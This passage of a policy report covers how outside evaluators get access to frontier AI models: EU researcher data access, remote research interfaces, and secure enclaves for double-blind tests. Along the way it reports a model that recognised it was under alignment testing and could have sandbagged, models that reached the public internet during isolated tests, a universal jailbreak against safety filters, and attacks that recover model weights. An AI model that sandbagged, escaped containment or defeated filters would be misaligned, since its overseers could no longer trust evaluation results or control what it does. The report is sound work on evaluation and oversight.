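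Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Ireland's is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, whose *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) counted 15 of the 25 designated services as the regulator's responsibility.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure, and may ask only for the data and time periods that the research needs. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or assess what the platform does about them. Finally, the applicants must commit to publishing the results free of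 charge. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either directly to the deciding coordinator or to the one in the researcher's own country, which forwards the application with a non-binding opinion.
2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to assess the application. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to give the researcher the specified data.
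3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
4. A platform that objects must propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
5. If the two sides still disagree, they can try mediation, or the platform can go to court.

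The fourth step matters most for trade secrets. If a platform shows that a request would expose one, it must still offer an alternative and let the coordinator judge it. After granting access, the coordinator continues monitoring and can withdraw access at any time if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

The detailed rules came later, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. The coordinator chooses how the researcher gets the data, taking into account the data's sensitivity and the platform's trade secrets. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) describes one option, a secure processing environment. Researchers analyse the data on a controlled computer system, and its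 operator decides what they may display, copy or take away. If the platform is the operator, it can also watch the researchers work.

Platforms must document the data they supply, including its structure and any changes to it, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM. A log of changes could help researchers notice an error like the one in Facebook's link data, although the company still writes the log. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers don't have to guess what to ask for.

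### Forty-nine applications

Researchers had filed 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said at about the same time that no researcher had yet obtained any such data. The coordinators had still approved no applications by mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Weller also found the platforms' data catalogues superficial.

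Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok might have affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to supply, and for non-public material such as posts users had reported and internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

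The applicants could not prove that they worked for their universities because their documents were not in English or Irish. The coordinator also wanted more evidence of their independence, security and publication plans, and a better justification for the data and time periods. They had written the application like one for a research grant, and concluded that they should have involved their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept much of the blame, and they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. Their experience shows how demanding the procedure is, but it does not show that a well-prepared team would fail.

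Platforms cannot object until they receive a reasoned request, so the trade-secret objection remained untested as long as the coordinators approved nothing. A request that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch made in the first week of the new rules may eventually test it. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI-written summary at the top. Google has commercial reasons to keep those figures private, but news publishers cannot measure their losses without them.

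Enforcement has so far concerned public data. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for three breaches that included obstructing researchers. X's terms barred even eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically.

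Those findings are provisional, and a company can respond by offering commitments. Meta has done so on other parts of its case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, of 30 November 2026, bound Meta to its commitments on how users report illegal posts and challenge moderators' decisions. Those commitments do not settle the complaint about researcher access. Platforms also disagree with researchers over which data count as public, and some answer requests slowly.

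### Proposals to extend the system to AI

ChatGPT will soon come under Article 40. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties will apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who three years earlier had explored ways to designate ChatGPT, welcome the decision in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They expect researchers to investigate how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, and whether OpenAI's precautions against systemic risks are adequate.

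The scope of the right is uncertain. The Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it doesn't, they think the law covers how OpenAI trains and designs the model, because those choices affect the information users get. OpenAI could dispute that reading. The EU's AI Act gives regulators separate powers over AI models.

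An earlier proposal would have relied on the companies' consent. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service deter independent testing, because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may lose their account or face a lawsuit. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research, and to let independent bodies such as universities decide which researchers deserve protection. Signatories of an open letter supporting the idea urged AI companies not to repeat the mistakes of social media platforms. The proposal would protect people who test the public service, but would not give them access to reasoning traces, internal records or a version of the model without safeguards.

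Both proposals move the choice of researcher at least partly away from the company, and this part of the DSA would transfer well to AI. The coordinator vets the applicants, decides whether they need the data they request and rules on the company's objections. Under a similar system for AI, a developer could not turn away a critic by declining to sign a contract, and a verifier would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to be invited back. The duty to propose an alternative would also help, because a developer that refuses to give an evaluator fine-tuning access is not currently obliged to offer anything else.

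### Where AI models differ

A platform can often limit the damage from a leak by releasing less data, such as a sample of posts or totals with noise added, but a developer can't do this with a model's weights, which are useful mainly as a complete set. A developer asked for its weights could object on both security and trade-secret grounds, and would very likely succeed. It would then have to propose another route, probably an interface that let the verifier run the model without holding a copy. The coordinator would need enough technical skill to tell whether that interface allowed the planned tests, which is harder to judge than whether a university stores data safely.

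AI evaluators also need to act on the system, whereas Article 40 gives researchers data that a platform already has. A request for records of how often ChatGPT cites news sites would fit the law fairly well. A request to find out whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon would not, because the data would not exist until somebody ran the test, and OpenAI might reply that it does not have it. The 2020 election studies resemble an AI evaluation more closely than anything yet done under the DSA, since the researchers changed the system to see what happened. They could do so only because Meta agreed. A law for AI would have to grant a right to run experiments on a version that the developer agrees not to alter in the meantime.

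Much of what platforms hold is personal data about their users, and many of the conditions on vetted researchers exist to protect those people. An evaluator who tests an AI model on invented questions needs little or no personal data, so much of the paperwork could be dropped. Research on how people use a chatbot is an exception, because customers' conversations raise the same privacy problems as private posts. But an evaluator examines the product itself, and a developer could call almost anything about it a trade secret. That objection, which might arise in some cases under the DSA, could arise in nearly all AI evaluations.

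The procedure would also have to be much faster, because eighty working days, or about 16 weeks, is too long for tests that must finish before a model's release. The DSA ties a researcher's status to one project, so a second project needs a new application. A coordinator for AI could instead vet each team in advance, as a clearance scheme would, so that only the scope of a particular test remains to be decided when a model is ready. The rule on commercial interests would also need to change, or it might exclude companies whose business is testing models for developers.

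Article 40 also does little to keep a researcher's plans from the platform. The platform learns from the reasoned request what data the researcher wants, and the portal is supposed to display successful applications. This matters little to someone studying last year's posts, which the platform can no longer change, but an AI evaluator needs to keep the test questions from the developer. The coordinator could help by approving only the subject of the test, the type of access and the time allowed, though the questions would still reach the developer's servers during the test.

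## Remote interfaces that expose a model's internals without handing over its weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still let a verifier experiment on the model remotely. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines this general approach, structured access, as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from evading those rules by altering the system or building their own copy.

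Remote interfaces work because a model is both information and a tool. A developer who hands over the file of weights can't take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. But people can use the model as a tool without having the file, and the developer can withdraw that access at any time. Releasing only part of the information is a poor compromise. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and could then use the model however they liked.

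Shevlane was mostly concerned with misuse by customers, but also suggested that academics could run interpretability tests remotely to study what happens inside a private model.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, worked out what outside researchers would need. They reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they could not get access to suitable models. They recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface with more functions than the one they sell to customers. It would offer:

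- token probabilities, and control over how the model chooses each token;
- fine-tuning;
- continued access to old versions after a new release, so that others can repeat an experiment;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size;
- information about the model, including which version is answering.

They left out reading and editing the model's internals because the internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Most evaluations at the time needed little more than prompts and answers, but the researchers they interviewed expected to need more access as models improved.

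Developers have since given selected evaluators several of these functions, usually for a particular test and not through a permanent research interface.

### Token probabilities and the theft of one layer

Token probabilities let a verifier measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A verifier who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the interface reports the probability of each token in a text the verifier supplies, the verifier can multiply these probabilities to get the answer's probability from a single request. This only works for wordings the verifier thinks to test.

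The same numbers can reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. The copy matched the original up to a mathematical transformation. The attack also revealed each model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage).

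Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not try it. OpenAI, which had approved the research in advance, confirmed the widths but asked them not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A thief can't run a model with only its last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. But the leak came from features that had seemed harmless, so a developer designing a research interface needs to consider what its functions reveal when used together. Some defences would also hinder verifiers. Adding noise to the probabilities, for example, would make verifiers' measurements less accurate as well as hindering an attack. A developer could instead give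 exact probabilities only to vetted evaluators who have signed a contract.

### Reasoning traces and versions without safeguards

OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might cause the company to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised its alignment was being tested in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Without the traces, Apollo Research could have reported only that the model answered correctly.

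Traces are also good training material for a rival. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends contracts that forbid evaluators from logging outputs in ways that would help someone train a copy. The report, written for the British security think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. Such a ban cannot be complete, because evaluators have to keep some transcripts to justify their findings.

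Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Testers also saw the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each exchange, which helped them improve their attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests, and that this led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

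These functions reveal little about the weights, but they can produce dangerous answers and working methods for defeating the filters. An intruder who stole an evaluator's login could use the unprotected model directly. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers also does not prevent incidents like the one in AISI's cyber tests, because the model acts through whatever tools the evaluator connects to it. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by the security company Irregular, which had meant to isolate them.

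### Fine-tuning and activations

In remote fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads training examples, and the developer's servers train a private copy of the model on them and keep the altered weights. The evaluator can then test how much ability someone determined to misuse the model could bring out. The copy may answer requests that the original refuses, so it needs the same precautions as a version without safeguards. The uploaded examples also reveal the evaluator's methods to the developer.

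OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company did the fine-tuning for this test itself on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. Outside assessors reviewed its methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to run such large experiments. The argument about equipment is weaker for remote fine-tuning, since the developer could run an evaluator's training on its own machines. Reviewers can find mistakes in a developer's experiment, but they depend on the developer for the evidence.

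An evaluator can use a model's activations to detect when it recognizes a test without saying so, and to suppress that recognition. But activations are also the most direct route to the weights through an interface. Much of a model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, so someone who sees enough of the inputs and outputs can work out the weights. Bucknall and Trager warned that a thief with comprehensive access to activations could infer the approximate weights without much difficulty. An evaluator who sees a few values from one layer learns far less about the weights. Nobody has established how the risk grows between these extremes, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open research question.

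Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access overall, though they think permission to read them carries the greater risk of theft. Their main worry about changes is that an attacker could remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. This danger is much smaller if the interface applies every change to a temporary copy that customers never use.

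Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists activations or gradients in its account of what it gave evaluators.

### Sending the experiment to the model

Remote execution lets a verifier study a model's activations without receiving them. The verifier sends a program to the developer's server, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University built with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, does this for models whose weights are already public. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers researchers free remote access.

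Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code using NNsight, a free tool that gives access to each part of the model.
2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It turns the code into a graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model, and sends this to NDIF.
3. NDIF's server, which already has the model loaded, carries out these operations as the model runs.
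4. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the words "The truth is the" to complete and sets three of its internal values to 10. The change reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The researcher receives the model's output but none of its other internal values.

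NDIF applies these changes only to the request that specifies them, so many researchers can share one copy of a model. Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own staff, let them run any code they liked, so each user needed a separate copy. Remote execution is also faster than sending activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster for experiments of this kind than Petals, which works that way.

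The NDIF team thinks companies could adopt its method for closed models. A developer would probably find a graph of known operations easier to check than arbitrary code. But NDIF has not tested whether the method keeps weights secret, because anyone can download the weights of the models it hosts. A closed version would have to reject requests to save the weights, including requests that disguise the weights as another result.

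Reading internals is practical on large models too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used AISI's tool to read the internals of GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. The trial used encrypted hardware from Tinfoil, which published the report on its blog. Encryption added about a third to the running time, but the slower mode that the tool requires had a larger effect. In timings without encryption, that mode raised one run from 0.45 to about 1.6 seconds.

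### How much may leave the server

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the server. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second, so a thief could copy the file in about 13 minutes. If the server lets out only 1 GB a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days. By then, if better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, training an equivalent model would take about a sixteenth as much computing as it did at the start.

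The limit also affects honest verifiers. Suppose one layer of this model produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each. This comes to about 33 kilobytes (KB) per token, or 33 GB for a million tokens. Downloading those activations would take a verifier 33 days, and the activations from 100 such layers would be more than three times the size of the model. The analysis therefore has to run next to the model. For example, a simple probe that looks for signs of lying needs about one number for each of the layer's 16,384 values, and can give each token a single score.

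| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 33 GB | 33 days |
| The probe's scores for a million tokens | 2 megabytes (MB) | About 3 minutes |
| The probe itself | 33 KB | About 3 seconds |

The developer would have to set one limit for all users combined, since ten accomplices with separate allowances could copy the weights in 100 days. The thief could also halve the time again by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. A limit of 10 MB a day would lengthen the original theft to more than 270 years and still be enough for the probe and its scores.

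A cap on volume does little to protect small secrets, since a description of a new training method might fit in a few kilobytes. Even 1 GB of plain text is roughly 250 million tokens, which would be plenty for training an imitation. The cap would also be hard to apply to the servers that answer the public, because a popular chatbot sends its users far more than 1 GB a day. A developer would therefore need separate machines for its research interface, which Bucknall and Trager also suggested for security reasons.

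### When the developer sees the queries and controls the model

All of these measures protect the developer from the verifier, but the verifier's questions still arrive on the developer's computers. Remote execution also exposes the verifier's methods, because the developer receives the analysis code. Some security measures increase this exposure. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries, which would help catch a thief but would also show the developer what an honest evaluator is looking for.

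OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not keep the evaluator's queries. The evaluator has to take this on trust, as with any such promise. A developer could also separate the staff who watch for theft from those who train models, and let the security staff see the queries only after an alarm. That would make deliberate misuse of the queries harder, but an outsider would still find the arrangement difficult to check.

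The developer could also alter the model it serves, for example by sending an evaluator's account to a better-behaved version. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends clear, stable version numbers, which prevent confusion after an honest update but don't prove that the named version gave the answer. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and final release candidates. An evaluator with access to a final candidate can later ask the public version similar questions and look for differences. Token probabilities make this comparison more sensitive, because they can reveal a change that leaves most answers the same. But the evaluator may not be able to distinguish deception from a late improvement, and a developer that recognised the evaluator's account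 could serve the altered model both times.

Mozilla also proposes that an independent body run the access programme. Such a body could choose the researchers, give them accounts that don't reveal who they are, and investigate complaints. But if the developer ran the model, it would still see their questions. The body could prevent this by running the model itself, but it would then need a copy of the weights and would have to protect it as well as the developer does.

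A contract that penalizes the developer for substituting another model would give the evaluator some reason to trust the developer. If that is not enough, the evaluator needs technical protection. Secure enclaves can hide its questions from the developer, and cryptographic proofs can show which model answered them.

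## Secure enclaves for evaluations that stay confidential on both sides

A secure enclave lets a developer's model answer an evaluator's questions on a computer that neither of them can look inside. Chip makers designed enclaves for the simpler case of a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company and may worry that the company will read the data on it, or run a different program and send back false results. Two organisations that distrust each other can use the same hardware, but they also need special software and must agree on what the enclave will run.

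### From the chip to the signed report

Intel's enclave technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work, has a similar protected mode. Trask and colleagues' *Double Blind Evals* explains how the protection builds up from the chip:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
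2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Cloud staff who inspect the memory see only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.
3. As the software loads, each layer measures the next, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all.
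4. The enclave generates its own pair of keys for receiving data. The chip then signs a report that contains the measurements and the enclave's public key.

If $sk$ is the chip's private key, $m$ the measurements, $pk_E$ the enclave's public key and $n$ a random number that the customer has just sent, the signature is

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m,\,pk_E,\,n).$$

The random number $n$ prevents the cloud company from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the report contains $n$, and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If all three checks pass, the customer encrypts the data so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it.

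The customer still needs to know what the measurements stand for, because a hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program but not what the program does. A reproducible build solves this by letting anyone compile the public source code and get the same file, with the same hash. Huawei's British reviewers spent years trying to do this with the company's equipment. A customer who lacks the time can rely on someone else's rebuild, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

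The software must also be safe to use. On an ordinary operating system, an administrator could log in remotely and change the program after the chip had signed its report. An enclave therefore runs a reduced system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its applications have little or no ability to send messages out.

Customers cannot rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, because the chip maker keeps their source code secret. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same versions, so a cloud company cannot use these layers to target one customer. Customers can also refuse to use a chip that runs an outdated version. But a flaw in these layers exposes everyone who uses the chip.

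### Two customers in one enclave

These measures protect a customer from the cloud operator, but they do not protect two customers of the same enclave from each other. If one supplies a program and the other supplies data, the program can read the data and might send it out.

If both parties can read the whole program first, they can easily make sure it won't reveal their secrets. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the signed report to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then sends in a balance.

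An evaluation is harder because the code may also be secret. A developer's inference code can reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's scoring code can reveal its methods. But an evaluator who cannot read the inference code cannot tell whether it sends the test questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that programmers build secret programs largely from public parts. A model's inference code consists mostly of calls to small functions in free libraries such as PyTorch. A function that adds two tables of numbers, for example, reveals nothing about the model and cannot reach the network. The two sides can therefore agree on an allow-list of harmless functions. The developer hides the secret portions of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those portions call only functions on the list. The evaluator does not learn how the developer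 combined the functions, but knows that none of them can send its questions out. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way. PySyft, free software from OpenMined, manages the uploads and runs code only after both sides have approved it.

An allow-list blocks secret messages, but the enclave still has to release a result, and a dishonest program could hide information in it. If both sides receive a score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, there are 1,001 possible scores, so each run can leak at most $\log_2 1001$, or about 10 bits, which is roughly one letter of a test question. If the enclave released a thousand full answers instead, they would have room for the whole test. The two sides therefore need to agree on what leaves the enclave, and who gets it, as carefully as they agree on the code.

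### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, Anthropic and staff from AISI first tried the procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately small. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

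Each organisation kept its files on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock files, then submitted the code with rules about how the code could use the real files and who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then fetched the real files over encrypted connections, ran the evaluation, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

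The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Participants said they had seen too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

The rehearsal showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but not that either would trust an enclave with something valuable, since all the files were public. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a commercial model.

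### Gemini and the unpublished prompts

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

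Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare the model, the test and the code for each.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to turn the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
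5. Each uploads its real files and its code, with any secret portions blacked out.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen.

The enclave was a virtual machine on Google's cloud with an Intel TDX processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

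Trask and colleagues do not publish Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or the running time, so the main result is that the evaluation worked. They put the enclave's computing overhead below 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 post on Nvidia's blog rather than measuring it in the Gemini test. The overhead was much higher in the trial on Tinfoil's encrypted hardware, although that trial used a much larger model and involved reading the model's internals.

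Some of Gemini's inference code stayed outside the allow-list, so AVERI could not inspect it. The inference software includes Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it, but the gap is serious because the allow-list is the part of the design meant to protect an evaluator from the model's owner. AVERI had to trust that Google's uninspected code would not misuse the prompts.

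AVERI also could not fully check the operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an exact build, because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator checking whether Google had cheated would therefore have had to rely on Google for part of the evidence.

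The enclave reduced how much AVERI had to rely on contracts and no-logging promises, though it did not replace them entirely.

Trask and colleagues now think the main bottleneck is human coordination, particularly legal agreements and code review. They want to make the checks nearly automatic. This is plausible for the signed report, which a computer can compare with published values. It will be harder for code review, since somebody still has to decide whether a new function is safe to put on the list.

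Hospitals face a similar problem when they test medical AI on patients' records. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that runs such tests in Google's enclaves without revealing the records or the model's code. A shared service could spare each new pair of organisations some of the work that the Gemini test required.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

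Nothing in the seven steps ties the weights in the enclave to the ones that serve customers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does. It has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave makes a compressed copy. It publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave, which runs the audit and releases a single overall result. A signed statement links this result to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the audit code. The enclave adds it to a public log.
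3. Customers later use the model in an enclave that refuses to load weights whose hash does not match the log. With each answer, they get a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

A customer could keep that statement and show it to a regulator if the model behaved worse than its audit suggested. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as a company accidentally putting the wrong version into service. The drawback for the developer is that it has to run its public service in enclaves too. Some companies already do this to protect their users' privacy. Google Cloud says that it runs part of Apple's private AI service on Intel TDX and Nvidia's protected processors.

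Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no AI processors, and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B. To fit the model into memory, they compressed each weight to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI processor.

| | In the enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | AI processor, no enclave |
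|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI processor, but only a little over twice as much as the same kind of ordinary processor without an enclave, so most of the extra cost came from the lack of AI hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable processors to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use.

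The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the original on the general-knowledge test, partly because of the compression and partly because it could take in less text at once. A signed statement can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike. If compression weakened a dangerous ability, an audit of the copy would make the original look safer than it is.

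### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several ways to defeat enclaves. All assume that the attacker controls the server's software, as a cloud company does, and some also require physical access to the machine.

Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). It works on the kind of memory in current servers, whereas two similar earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older kind. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by interfering with what a protected machine writes to its memory. Two other attacks, Mior and Skyfall, target AMD's enclaves (The Hacker News,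 *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attacks Intel's enclaves with software alone.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the victim can lose | How the chip makers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD) | Physical access, control of the server's kernel and parts costing under $1,000 | Secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports; Nvidia's attestation also fails | Both called physical attacks out of scope |
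| DDRop (Intel and AMD) | One brief visit, control of the server's software and parts costing about $160 | On Intel's enclaves, the contents of memory and the reliability of attestation | Both had advance notice, and had already ruled out physical attacks |
| Mior (AMD) | Control of the server's virtual machines and start-up software, and a device such as a graphics card | The contents of memory and the reliability of attestation | AMD issued firmware in August 2026 and planned an update for server makers in December |
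| Skyfall (AMD) | Control of the server's virtual machines | Data such as a disk-encryption key | AMD issued a fix in August 2026 and planned an update for server makers in November |
| TDXRay (Intel) | Control of the server's software | Users' prompts to a language model | Intel's security promises exclude this kind of leak |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the attack did not change Intel's earlier position on physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans to offer a fix and that there was no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside a laboratory. The chip makers' position may be reasonable for a customer whose cloud company guards its buildings well and has no interest in the data, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who wants to hide a test from the company that owns the building.

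TEE.fail, DDRop and TDXRay all affect the Intel technology that protected the Gemini test, although nobody has attacked that test. TDXRay is the most relevant because it recovers prompts while the processor is converting them into tokens, before they reach the AI processor. Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated it on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They told Google, Anthropic and others about it in November 2025. They also wrote a version of the conversion step that hides the pattern the attack depends on, and found the loss of speed acceptable. An evaluator could ask for such a version before sending any questions.

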